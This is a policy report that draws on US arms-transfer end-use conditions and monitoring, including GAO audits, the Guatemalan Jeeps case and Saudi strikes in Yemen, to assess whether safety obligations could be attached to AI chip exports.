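# Lessons from arms transfer conditions for attaching safety obligations to AI compute exports

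## What exporters can demand of a buyer of weapons or AI chips

Governments that export weapons usually make the buyer promise what it will use them for, who else may have them and how it will guard them. Such a promise is called an end-use condition, and the exporting state's checks on it, before or after delivery, are called end-use monitoring. The United States has written end-use conditions into its arms transfers since at least the 1940s. Since October 2022 it has also restricted exports of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, servers and data centres on which companies train and run AI models, and some chip licences now carry conditions too. Nearly all of these conditions are meant to keep chips away from unauthorised users. The question for this report is whether they could also oblige approved buyers to use AI responsibly, in a way the exporter could enforce. The arms trade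 is the natural place to look for evidence because it has by far the longer record of whether buyers keep their promises after the goods have left the country.

### One weapons sale, from request to delivery

Two statutes set the conditions on American weapons transfers. The Arms Export Control Act, which dates from 1968, covers weapons that the government sells and those that companies sell under government licence. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 covers weapons that the government gives as aid. American transfers of arms and military services reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

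A government that wants American missiles can ask the US government to sell them through a programme called Foreign Military Sales. Embassy staff then have to assess whether the buyer can use the missiles as intended and protect the technology inside them, and the President has to find that the sale will strengthen US security and promote world peace. The contract, called a "letter of offer and acceptance", contains the conditions the buyer accepts for the specific items it is ordering. For weapons given as aid, the conditions are in a standing agreement between the two governments, called a "Section 505 agreement".

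The core of those requirements is three promises, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*:

- Purpose: the buyer will not use the weapons for anything other than what the United States supplied them for.
- Transfer: the buyer will not hand them to anyone except its own officers, employees and agents unless the President consents. The President may not consent to a transfer that the United States would not make itself.
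- Security: the buyer will protect them to substantially the same degree as the US government would.

A companion section, the U.S. Code's *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States are authorized*, lists the permitted purposes, including internal security, legitimate self-defence, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and collective action consistent with the UN Charter. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of defense articles and defense services*, the matching part of the Foreign Assistance Act, has a similar list for aid. An individual agreement can be narrower, which matters a good deal because a government will describe most of its uses of a weapon as self-defence or internal security. Every sale agreement since November 1999 must also reserve a US right to verify credible reports that the buyer has used a weapon for an unauthorised purpose.

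The buyer can also go straight to the manufacturer, which then needs an export licence from the State Department. The U.S. Code requires licensing officials to consider whether the export would contribute to an arms race, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. On this route, the buyer makes the promises about sensitive items by signing an end-use certificate, which states who will use the weapons and commits the buyer not to transfer them without American consent.

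Congress made monitoring after delivery compulsory in 1996, though the U.S. Code requires only "reasonable assurance" that recipients are complying, and only "to the extent practicable". The Defense Department monitors government-to-government sales through a programme called Golden Sentry, and the State Department monitors commercial sales through Blue Lantern, which concentrates on high-risk exports. Under Golden Sentry, US officials in the buyer's country make at least one routine check a quarter, in the course of other duties. More sensitive weapons get an annual inspection of the storage site and a count by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile itself if a seal was broken.

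A buyer that breaks a promise can lose future supply, but the penalty has limits. Under the U.S. Code, a substantial violation of any of the three promises, measured by quantity or by the gravity of the consequences, ends credits and loan guarantees for further purchases. Cash sales and deliveries still due on earlier sales stop only if the buyer broke the promise about purpose. Either cut-off takes effect only if the President determines that the country is ineligible and reports this to Congress, or if Congress passes a joint resolution. If the President made the determination, the President can still let cash sales continue by certifying that a halt would significantly harm US security. The ban ends when the President finds that the violation has stopped and accepts the buyer's assurances that it will not recur. The Foreign Assistance Act also ends future transfers after a substantial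 violation, with exceptions. These penalties do not recover weapons already delivered, so the exporter's leverage depends on what the buyer still hopes to get from it.

### One chip export

AI chips are exported under different law from weapons because they are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods while the State Department licenses weapons. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The three promises of arms law do not apply to chips, so BIS has to write any conditions on a chip export into its own rules and licences.

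Whether an export needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and who owns the buyer. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, taking the highest result across the number formats it supports. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the rules of October 2023 required a licence to send any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to the restricted destinations, as well as some weaker chips that packed enough performance into each square millimetre. The buyer's ownership also affects BIS's decision. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse to let Nvidia's H100 go to China but would probably approve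 the same chip for a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. It would consider exports to a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent case by case.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell H200s to data-centre companies in China with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regarded as an effective bar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, on terms set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and must describe the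 physical security at the buyer's site. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

Several of the other terms cover remote customers, who can use the chips over a network from anywhere. The exporter must send BIS the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for checking who its customers are and who owns them, along with a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

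Remote access used to be largely outside export law. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s' worth) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

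In a Foreign Military Sale, one government makes promises to another, whereas under the H200 licence a company certifies information to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), much of it supplied by the company's customer. BIS states that it will routinely confirm the relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not set a schedule of visits like Golden Sentry's.

### What the conditions are meant to prevent

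Arms and chip exporters have three aims in common: to prevent misuse, retransfer and capability escalation.

Misuse is use of an item by its authorised holder for a purpose the conditions forbid. GAO, following the statutes, calls this a purpose violation. In one case in GAO's report, the Defense Department flagged a foreign partner's possible use of an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State Department officials decided that this was no violation, because the letter of offer and acceptance had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. The nearest compute example is an accusation by the US congressman John Moolenaar, who cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip popular in China. Tom's Hardware reported that the training probably needed more than 200 petaflops of computing power. A cluster that size would meet the US definition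 of a supercomputer, which brings restrictions on use. If the accusation is right, the breach lay in assembling the chips into such a cluster.

Retransfer means passing an item to another state, group or company after delivery, which requires the exporter's consent. A US embassy reported that an unauthorised non-state group was using American-supplied vehicles, and the State Department ruled it a violation. GAO does not explain how the group got them. If the group stole them, the better word is diversion, which covers any movement of an item to an unauthorised user, including theft and smuggling. A data-centre operator that sold its servers to another company would be retransferring them, and the November 2026 rule can apply to such a sale even if the seller had no part in the original export. Renting is harder to classify because the operator keeps the chips while the customer gets most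 of their value.

Capability escalation means altering, combining or learning from an exported item to gain a capability the exporter meant to withhold. The U.S. Code requires the arms monitoring programme to guard against reverse engineering for this reason. GAO mentions a partner that may have tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. The State Department had not finished investigating by February 2025, when the government was already considering giving the same partner more weapons of a similar kind. Chip buyers can escalate without breaking any rule. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing chips that fell just below them, and BIS later concluded that such chips could be almost as good for training AI as the restricted ones. One of them, the H800, was legal to sell to China until October 2023. CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model.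 R1 was good enough to contribute to a 3.1 percent fall in the Nasdaq in one day.

### Security conditions and safety obligations

A condition can serve any of these aims without making AI safer. A security condition keeps chips or model weights from unauthorised parties. A safety obligation requires the authorised user to limit harm from its own AI, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting incidents.

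In the H200 terms, the customer checks, the list of remote users, the clause on model weights and the requirement for guards are all security conditions. The ban on military use is in effect one too, because BIS defines military use partly by who the user is. Other terms protect American chip buyers: the exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay US orders, and that the computing power it ships to China is no more than half of what it ships to US customers. The terms require laboratory testing of the chip, but they don't oblige anyone to test an AI model or report an accident. A buyer could comply with all of these terms and still release a model that helps people break into hospital networks.

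Of the promises a weapons buyer makes, the one about what the weapons will be used for is closest to a safety obligation. It binds the authorised holder and concerns the holder's own conduct, as a duty of responsible AI use would. The promises about transfer and security resemble conditions that chips already carry. A good record on missing missiles is therefore weak evidence about whether safety obligations would work, and the record on misuse is better evidence.

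A purpose clause forbids certain uses, whereas a duty to test or report would require the user to do something that leaves records. An inspector may find it easier to check those records than to confirm that the user has avoided a forbidden use. But arms exporters have a body of law on what counts as abusing a weapon. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that after years of discussion states still have no specific code of which military and security uses of AI are too risky. An exporter that wanted to forbid "irresponsible" AI would have to write its own definition of the word.

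### Five questions to put to each case

Whether a condition on a missile or a server did any good depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Was the condition clear? The aircraft case fell at this point, before anyone had to establish what the aircraft had been doing.
2. Could a breach be seen? A count by serial number reveals a missing missile but not the target of one that the buyer fired, and GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to catch misuse. Counting chips has the same limit, because the count does not reveal what ran on them. Models are worse still: SIPRI notes that they nearly always cross borders as intangible transfers, which authorities may need digital forensics to detect.
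3. Could it be proved? Vehicles in the wrong hands do not show who handed them over. The case against Tencent relies on an estimate of how large a cluster its model needed.
4. Did the exporter act? The law leaves much of this to the President and Congress, who have other reasons to keep a buyer happy. It does happen. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country concerned and moved millions of dollars elsewhere.
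5. Could the buyer go elsewhere? If the penalty is the loss of future supply, it hurts only a buyer that cannot find a substitute. This applies to chips as much as to jets. After the first chip controls in October 2022, a US official conceded to Reuters that they would lose effect over time unless other countries joined in.

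## What US audits of arms monitoring have found

Auditors of American arms monitoring have examined whether officials notice when a buyer breaks a promise and what the government does once they suspect it. Most of the evidence on the government's response comes from GAO's September 2025 report, which covers government-to-government transfers from January 2019 to February 2025. GAO's staff read the records of suspected violations, interviewed officials at 10 diplomatic posts and visited five countries. They also asked the State Department for a detailed account of 12 incidents. They chose these to show a variety of cases, so the results can't be generalized to all incidents.

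### What became of 158 suspected violations

The State Department investigates suspected violations but does not systematically track them. It relies on a list kept by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs Golden Sentry. In February 2025 the list held 158 incidents, most of them reported since 2019. The list was incomplete because State officials cannot add incidents to it, and GAO found three missing incidents.

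| What the list showed about State's investigation | Open cases | Closed cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| No information | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

State had received 23 of the 53 open cases more than three years earlier. Of the 62 closed cases that had some information, 30 had entries that lacked a clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred. That leaves 32 cases with a clear finding, about a fifth of the list.

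Some of this may be bad record-keeping rather than neglect. State officials told GAO that they look into every incident they hear about. But when GAO asked for paperwork on the 12 selected incidents, State had no record of findings or actions for 10 of them, and its officials had to search old emails.

State did not investigate at least one serious case. It learned of an April 2022 incident in which an adversary had obtained American items, including an anti-tank missile. DSCA's list gave the missile's serial number, so the government knew exactly which missile it was. The list showed the case as closed in 2024, but the State official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it.

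Another case concerned an allegation from February 2020 that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. The case was still open five years later. When GAO interviewed the responsible official in March 2025, he did not remember the allegation and said he would need to know more about how the vehicle was acquired before deciding whether to gather further information.

In one case, the State Department investigated a possible violation properly. In January 2023 a partner moved military vehicles between units of its own government. State's staff asked US officials in the country for details, read the transfer agreements and consulted the department's lawyers. By March they had decided that the move was not a violation but that the partner should correct it. Two years later, in April 2025, they were still working with the partner to correct it.

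While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners involved. This doesn't prove that any of the sales was a mistake, because a suspected violation may turn out not to be one, and GAO does not break the total down by partner or by how serious the incident was. But for 10 of the 12 incidents, State had no written finding for embassy staff to consult when they assessed the partner's next order. A partner whose orders keep going through also has little reason to fear an open investigation.

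Congress can cut off supply itself, but only if it knows about a violation. The State Department told Congress of three violations during the period. One was a failure to secure American items, which the department mentioned in an informal briefing. The other two happened in a single country, where a hostile non-state group was operating American-supplied vehicles. The department took 30 weeks to decide on and report the second of these two. It judged none of the three to be "substantial", which is the legal threshold for ending future transfers.

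State could not show that it had considered whether to tell Congress about the more than 150 other incidents. Its officials also couldn't confirm that Congress had been told about five apparently unauthorised transfers on DSCA's list. This was partly because they were applying a stricter test than the law does. The Arms Export Control Act requires a prompt report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but the officials said they typically wait until they have confirmed one. Investigations can stay open for years, so Congress may wait just as long.

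### Misuse in front of the embassy

Every confirmed violation whose type GAO gives in the 2025 report concerned transfer or security, not misuse. One possible reason is that buyers rarely misuse American weapons. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of monitoring in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, suggests another, which is that inspectors weren't looking for misuse.

The audit followed an incident in Guatemala City. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States had given Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces fighting drug trafficking and other crime in border areas. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed commission against organised crime, which was reportedly investigating his campaign's finances. The same day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy. Observers later saw them parked outside the commission's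 headquarters. US officials regarded this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official said the Jeeps were there to "protect different justice and security entities".

Misuse is rarely easier to detect than in this case, but the agencies still handled it badly. They reviewed at least five allegations about the Jeeps between 2018 and 2021 but initially recorded only one in their tracking documents. Neither the State Department nor the Defense Department opened an official investigation. State decided that investigating was not its job because the Jeeps had come through a counter-narcotics programme outside Golden Sentry, while Defense said that it only reports allegations to State.

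The Defense Department eventually imposed a penalty. Its policy review concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the Jeeps, and in February 2019 the department stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. It also withheld 38 more Jeeps, worth almost $3 million, but had no authority to retrieve the ones already delivered. In May 2022 it asked Guatemala to move those from the task forces to the army. Guatemala agreed but had not done so by July.

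In October 2021, news and social media accounts alleged that Guatemalan forces had used the Jeeps in response to protests against a mining company in the town of El Estor. Defense Department officials studied the photographs but could not establish where or when they were taken. Guatemala denied sending the Jeeps, and the inquiry was inconclusive.

Putting the Jeeps under Golden Sentry would probably not have changed much. Officials told GAO they would have responded the same way. They also said the programme checks whether a recipient still has the equipment and is guarding it, and is not meant to verify how the recipient uses it. This is odd, because the programme's own guidance lists preventing misuse as one of its aims.

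In its written reply, the Defense Department argued that third parties are more likely to reveal misuse because its inspectors do not watch equipment in operation. It also said that concerns about end use are rare and usually come from honest misunderstandings, and that buyers have a strong interest in keeping the United States willing to supply them. The list of incidents gives some support to the claim that concerns are rare, since 158, mostly from six years, is not many for a country that arms more than 100 partners. But a low count is weak evidence that buyers comply when the monitoring isn't designed to detect misuse.

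Officials do not always follow up on what third parties report, which makes relying on third parties harder to defend. Twelve of the incidents on DSCA's list came from news or social media, but neither department looked into a 2018 *Miami Herald* article reporting that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. State officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a government programme. They also had not considered searching State's own human rights reports for signs of misuse. When GAO later recommended that State take in outside allegations of civilian harm, State called the idea impractical.

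### What counting weapons can and can't catch

Monitoring is better at establishing whether the buyer still has a weapon and is storing it safely. GAO describes an inventory that revealed missing night-vision devices, and an official who noticed markings on some vehicles suggesting that the partner might have passed them to an unauthorised unit. State also confirmed that one partner had moved American fighter jets to bases the US government had not approved. Partners reported 15 of the incidents on DSCA's list, including lost items and storage problems.

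However, the counts are reliable only if staff know which items need checks. In El Salvador, the Defense Department's records listed 303 items that needed annual serial-number checks, but another spreadsheet showed checks on only 35 over five years. GAO learned that staff had wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt. Staff made the same mistake with 70 night-vision devices in Honduras, where a spreadsheet nevertheless showed the required checks as complete.

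Routine monitoring of less sensitive equipment is even looser. One official met the quarterly requirement by looking at a social media post of a US-supplied plane carrying COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration. Even so, the posts in Guatemala and Honduras each recorded checks in all four quarters in only one of the five years GAO examined.

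In practice, inspectors also have discretion over what to report. The Defense Department's manual tells them to report every potential violation immediately, but officials in four countries told GAO that they might first help the partner fix a problem such as the wrong lock on a storage door. That seems sensible for a minor problem, but a Defense Department official said staff might also not report unsecured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the partner. Clearer standards would help. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Transferred to U.S. Southern Command* (2025), which covers partners in Latin America and the Caribbean, recommended that DSCA make its physical security checklists clear and consistent.

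War makes it difficult even to count transferred weapons. Between Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and a review by the State Department Office of Inspector General, the United States committed about $30 billion in civilian and military security assistance to Ukraine. In 2024 GAO reported that the Defense Department had struggled to reach the sites in Ukraine where it was meant to inspect the most sensitive weapons. DSCA had changed its manual in 2022 to let partners in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the results, to supplement direct observation by Americans.

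When a partner does its own count, the exporter relies on that partner's word that it has complied. The count may be accurate, and Ukraine in particular had strong reason to keep its main arms supplier satisfied. But officials at the posts warned GAO that some partners are more willing or able than others to report their own problems.

### Why Blue Lantern's results aren't a violation rate

The published results of Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for monitoring commercial arms sales, look more like a measure of compliance, but an unfavourable result need not mean that anyone misused or passed on a weapon. State closed 341 checks in fiscal year 2024, of which 123 (36 percent) were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarises the programme's annual reports. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate (32 cases), followed by derogatory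 information about a foreign party or doubts about its reliability (27) and the involvement of an unlicensed party (22). Another 11 cases involved a lack of secure storage, and only four involved unauthorised re-export or retransfer.

Those four cases are only the retransfers that State identified among the exports it checked, so they do not show that retransfer is rare. When a company refuses to cooperate, State has not learned where the goods are. The listed causes also account for only 107 of the 123 cases.

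In fiscal year 2025, State closed more than 350 checks, and the unfavourable share fell to 27 percent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Refusals to cooperate rose to 55. The firm's summary does not include a figure for retransfer. The causes it lists add up to 118, which is more than 27 percent of 350, so State probably recorded several causes for some cases. By comparison, State found inconsistent or unverifiable information in more than 40 percent of cases in fiscal year 2019.

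State does not choose its checks at random, so these percentages do not measure the share of buyers who break their promises. It screens applications against a watch list, which had about 241,000 entries in fiscal year 2024. That year it reviewed 102,907 name matches and opened 292 checks. According to GAO, officials consider 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar end user, and do not have to make a set number of checks. Many checks take place before State issues a licence, when the buyer has not yet received anything it could misuse.

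Suppose 50 of 1,000 exports, or 5 percent, are bad. If officials check 100 exports and use warning signs to find 36 of the bad ones, they will report that 36 percent of checks were unfavourable. A random sample of 100 would turn up about five. Even if buyers' behaviour stayed the same, the published percentage would rise if officials got better at spotting trouble, and fall if they checked more exports and had to include less suspicious ones. The number of new checks rose by about a third in fiscal year 2025, so the drop from 36 to 27 percent may have little to do with compliance.

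Some of the regional figures also rest on very few cases. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent in a year, but the region accounted for about six of the checks State opened in fiscal year 2024, or 2 percent.

DSCA's list of 158 incidents also cannot be used to estimate a rate of violation, because it mixes incidents found through inspections, press reports and confessions. To estimate that rate, an exporter would have to inspect a random sample of deliveries without letting buyers refuse.

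### Gun exports and the office that licenses chips

In March 2020, the State Department transferred responsibility for exports of most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms to BIS, the Commerce Department office that also licenses AI chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) compared the three fiscal years before the change with fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The value of these exports rose 7 percent after inflation, from $960 million to $1.03 billion. Sales to resellers drove the increase, particularly in countries with a high risk of diversion or misuse.

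BIS had no staff dedicated to end-use checks in regions with a high risk of firearms diversion. It could ask Commerce's International Trade Administration to make the checks, but that agency's main job is to help American companies sell abroad. Its staff might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, which could stop the sales. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these duties separate. GAO doesn't show that any particular check was biased, but inspectors in that position have a clear incentive to be lenient.

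A check may also fail to reach the gun's final recipient. If BIS inspects a freight forwarder, it may confirm that the forwarder is passing the goods on properly without learning where they ended up. In one case, someone diverted a legally exported American firearm to a neighbouring country, where it was used in a political assassination.

Commerce responded to cases like this by restricting who could buy, rather than relying on better checks after delivery. It paused new licences for non-government buyers in October 2023. In May 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for such buyers in 36 high-risk countries and cut the usual life of a firearms licence from four years to one. A shorter licence lets the exporting government reconsider more often, which is useful when it has few inspectors, but it does not affect guns already delivered.

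### What has changed since the audits

State agreed with all six recommendations in GAO's 2025 report. Under them, State would define which incidents it wants reported, set steps and deadlines for investigations, and make a named office responsible for those investigations. It would also record its findings, share them with DSCA and the embassies, and adopt a procedure for deciding what to tell Congress. GAO cannot force an agency to comply, as The Intercept (2025) pointed out, and GAO's web page for the report lists all six recommendations as open. In GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent on 1 September, the office's acting head asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to give high priority to two areas, including State's handling of these violations.

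The Defense Department has made more progress, mostly on counting equipment. By June 2026 it had told its regional commands to review monitoring data at least quarterly, which should catch errors like those in El Salvador and Honduras, according to GAO. It had also written a policy for handling allegations about equipment outside Golden Sentry, such as the Guatemalan Jeeps. The policy commits the department to deciding with State who should investigate.

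An executive order of February 2026 on arms sales then required new criteria for deciding which weapons get the strictest monitoring. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), issued in May, directs the military departments to consider three dangers:

- an adversary learning critical secrets from the weapon
- the compromise of the encryption inside it
- a small, easily hidden weapon reaching people who would use it for sabotage, insurrection or terrorism

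All three concern weapons reaching the wrong hands, not what the approved buyer does with them. Congress can still press for strict monitoring of a particular sale. A further DSCA memo in August, *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026), closed several audit recommendations by clarifying the manual's wording without changing policy.

Other changes could lead to lighter supervision. According to the legal summary *Trump Administration Seeks to Establish America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, the February order also created a task force to promote American military sales and called for a plan to cut back the process for approving transfers to third parties. Saliman (2026) reported in *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment* that the Defense Department finished moving DSCA from its policy office to its acquisition office the same month. It is too early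 to tell whether either change has affected inspections.

The Defense Department agreed in 2022 to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that buyers use American equipment only for its intended purpose. In December 2025, its officials told GAO they were working with State to carry out a study.

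## Conditions on the use of weapons in Yemen and Gaza

Golden Sentry's inspectors don't find out where a buyer's bombs land. But UN investigators, journalists and aid agencies published detailed accounts of strikes on civilians in Yemen and Gaza by forces that depend heavily on American weapons. These wars therefore show how an exporter responds to misuse once others have reported it.

### What Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had promised

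In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began bombing Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, had taken the capital, Sanaa, and the coalition wanted to restore the UN-recognised government. The Yemen Data Project, an independent group that tracks the bombing, recorded 25,054 coalition air raids before a ceasefire in April 2022. One raid can include several dozen strikes, so the number of strikes is higher, according to the project's *Saudi Air War 2015-2022*. The UN estimates that coalition strikes killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians up to August 2021.

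In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, the US Defense Department handled military support for Saudi Arabia and the UAE worth at least $54.6 billion, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Almost all of it was equipment, training and services that the two countries bought with their own money. They could use the weapons for purposes allowed by US law, including legitimate self-defence and collective action consistent with the UN Charter.

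The coalition could argue that the whole war fell within those purposes, because it was supporting a recognised government and the Houthis were attacking Saudi Arabia from the air. The dispute about misuse is therefore mostly about individual strikes, where the condition was vague. Under Defense Department policy, officials are to report any sign that a buyer has used American weapons against anything other than a legitimate military target. But neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had defined "misuse", and officials from both told GAO that harm to civilians would not necessarily count.

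Legally, they were right. The laws of war allow an attack on a military target that also kills civilians if the attacker takes precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. To decide whether a strike on a wedding broke these laws, an investigator has to know what the commanders thought they were hitting.

### Tying a strike to an American weapon

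The most direct evidence is a bomb fragment from an August 2018 strike. The coalition hit a school bus in northern Yemen with a US-supplied bomb and killed at least 40 children, as DeCamp recounts in *US Resumes Refueling Saudi Fighter Jets for Yemen War After Eight Years* (2026). The coalition admitted error the following month.

Weapon fragments are reliable evidence only if the people who collect them are reliable. In September 2026, after the war had restarted, a Saudi strike on a prison killed 35 civilians. Yemen's Mine Action Center identified the weapon as an American satellite-guided 2,000-pound bomb, according to DeCamp's *Saudi Airstrikes in Yemen Killed at Least 66 Civilians and Wounded 90* (2026). The Houthis run the center, so the finding would benefit from independent confirmation.

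*Washington Post* reporters Lee, Kelly and Mirza (2022) also looked at aircraft. In *Saudi-led airstrikes in Yemen have been called war crimes*, they found that the United States had supported most of the air force squadrons in the campaign. Squadron support is weaker evidence about any one strike than a fragment is, but it shows how much of the air war relied on American help.

A UN investigative team went further and judged whether strikes were lawful. From 2018 it published accounts of dozens of coalition strikes that hit people at weddings and funerals, in hospitals and on buses. It found reasonable grounds to believe that coalition members may have committed war crimes. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council voted against renewing the team's mandate. An exporter that relies on outsiders to detect misuse can lose their reporting through such a vote.

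### What the two departments investigated

GAO asked for examples of officials reporting or investigating possible misuse by Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Neither department could provide one from the seven years to 2021. State's comptroller disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said the department had supplied documents showing its oversight, WTOP (2022) reported. GAO did not change its conclusion in response to the documents.

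The same officials did investigate claims that the two countries had passed American equipment to others or lost control of it. The State Department said it had looked into every allegation of an unauthorised transfer. US officials made a special check on two anti-tank missiles that Saudi Arabia had allegedly dropped from the air in 2015 and lost track of. War and distance clearly didn't rule out an inquiry, but the government had no similar procedure for investigating the bombing of a hospital.

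Officials gave practical reasons for the gap. Staff at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, did not know how their colleagues in Saudi Arabia and the UAE would find out what a bomb had hit. But some of the gap came from what officials chose to ask. The American officials in Saudi Arabia who prepare new sales said they generally don't consider how the buyer used earlier equipment. Lewis (2019), in *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, had already examined US support to the coalition and identified gaps in policy and information.

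State also followed the coalition's own investigators, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, which an American adviser had helped to set up. By March 2021 the team had completed 219 investigations and presented 48 of them to the press. It found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight of the 48 and for damage to civilian property in another four. In two cases it recommended holding officers legally accountable. The UN investigators noted that the team often blamed "technical error" and that coalition procedures did not appear to change afterwards.

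In 2018 Congress required the State Department to certify three times whether the Saudi and Emirati governments were taking demonstrable steps to reduce civilian harm. If State could not certify that they were, the United States would have to stop paying to refuel coalition aircraft in flight, with some exceptions. State made the first certification in September 2018. Its supporting memo said that both governments were complying with their agreements on American weapons "with rare exception", but did not explain the exceptions. In November the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed to end the refuelling, and State skipped the other two certifications, saying they were no longer required. GAO disagreed, and as of April 2026 it was still waiting for State to give Congress the information.

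GAO's audit led to one new procedure, the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, which State issued in August 2023. It covers reports that a foreign government has harmed civilians with American equipment. Officials analyse the incident, assess what it means for policy and draw up a response, which can include steps to prevent a repeat. The procedure applies to new reports, so it does not cover the earlier strikes that prompted it.

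### The suspension of "offensive" weapons

In February 2021 President Biden announced that the United States would end its support for offensive operations in Yemen, including relevant arms sales. The State Department paused two sales of munitions to Saudi Arabia but never defined "offensive". Officials told GAO that they considered the threats to Saudi borders and infrastructure when deciding which weapons qualified. The US military mission in Saudi Arabia said that everything it sold had to be for defensive purposes, but could not define "defensive". In November 2021 the State Department approved a sale of air-to-air missiles, which was easier to justify because Saudi Arabia could not use them against targets on the ground.

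The bombing continued after the announcement. Eleven months later, in January 2022, coalition air raids killed 139 civilians and wounded 287, the worst monthly toll since October 2016. A strike on a migrant detention centre caused at least 91 of the deaths. The suspension affected only future supply, and Saudi Arabia still had aircraft and a stock of bombs.

The raids against the Houthis stopped with the ceasefire, and the State Department lifted the suspension in August 2024. "Saudis have met their end of the deal," a senior official said in Reuters' *US to lift ban on offensive weapons sales to Saudi Arabia* (2024). A department spokesman said there had been no Saudi airstrike into Yemen since the truce, according to AFP's *US lifts arms curbs on Saudi Arabia* (2024). Amnesty International USA (2024) called the decision reckless because of the harm earlier transfers had done. Fortune (2024)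 reported that by October the US government had approved a sale to Saudi Arabia worth more than $1 billion, including Hellfire missiles.

Comparing the dates of the policy with the dates of the bombing gives little sign that one drove the other.

| Period | New US sales of air-to-ground munitions | Saudi air raids on the Houthis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | Suspended | Continued, with the worst month for civilians in five years |
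| April 2022 to July 2024 | Suspended | None recorded |
| August 2024 to June 2026 | Considered case by case | None recorded |
| From July 2026 | Considered case by case | Resumed |

Raids continued under the suspension, then stopped while it was still in force, and did not resume for almost two years after it ended. The ceasefire fits this timing much better than the suspension does. The suspension may have helped bring about the ceasefire by making the war more costly for Saudi Arabia, as the administration implied. But the Saudis had other reasons to want a truce, including Houthi missiles and a ground war that the coalition had not won in seven years, and we can't separate these causes with only one case.

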